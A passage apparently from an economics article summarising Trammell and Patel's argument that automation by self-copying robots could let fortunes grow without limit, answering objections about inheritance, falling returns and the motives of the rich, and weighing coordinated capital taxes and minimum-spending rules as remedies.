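Imas objects that fortunes disperse at death, that returns fall as people get enough of what machines make, and that most people seek wealth to be admired. On the first point, Patel added that before index funds existed, even careful heirs found it hard to keep up with the economy, because they could easily miss the small fraction of companies that produced most of the later growth. Both facts help explain why the old industrial dynasties don't own everything today, but neither has to hold in future. Heirs can now buy a broad share of the stock market, and some families use trusts that prevent their descendants from spending the money quickly. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but Trammell and Patel point out that this would hardly slow the growth of a foundation that earned far more than that.

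As for falling returns, Trammell replied that the return depends on what the saver wants to buy. Suppose one robot can become 100 in a year by building copies, but the number of concert tickets each robot sells for falls by 99%. Selling one robot now then buys as many tickets as selling 100 a year later. A concert lover gains nothing by waiting, but someone who wants robots to explore space gets 100 times as many. Falling returns of this kind would persuade Tom to spend but give Mia no reason to stop saving, so the gap between them could grow even faster.

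The wish for admiration may well drive most rich people, but others want a longer life or a universe full of happy minds. If wealth became concentrated enough, a few people with such goals could keep computing power scarce.

Governments could prevent that concentration. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, but think countries would have to coordinate it, because owners could build new robot factories wherever taxes were lowest. They also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as foundations already must. Such a rule would stop Mia's fortune from outgrowing Tom's, but it wouldn't make her want a concert ticket, and she might spend the money on more rockets.
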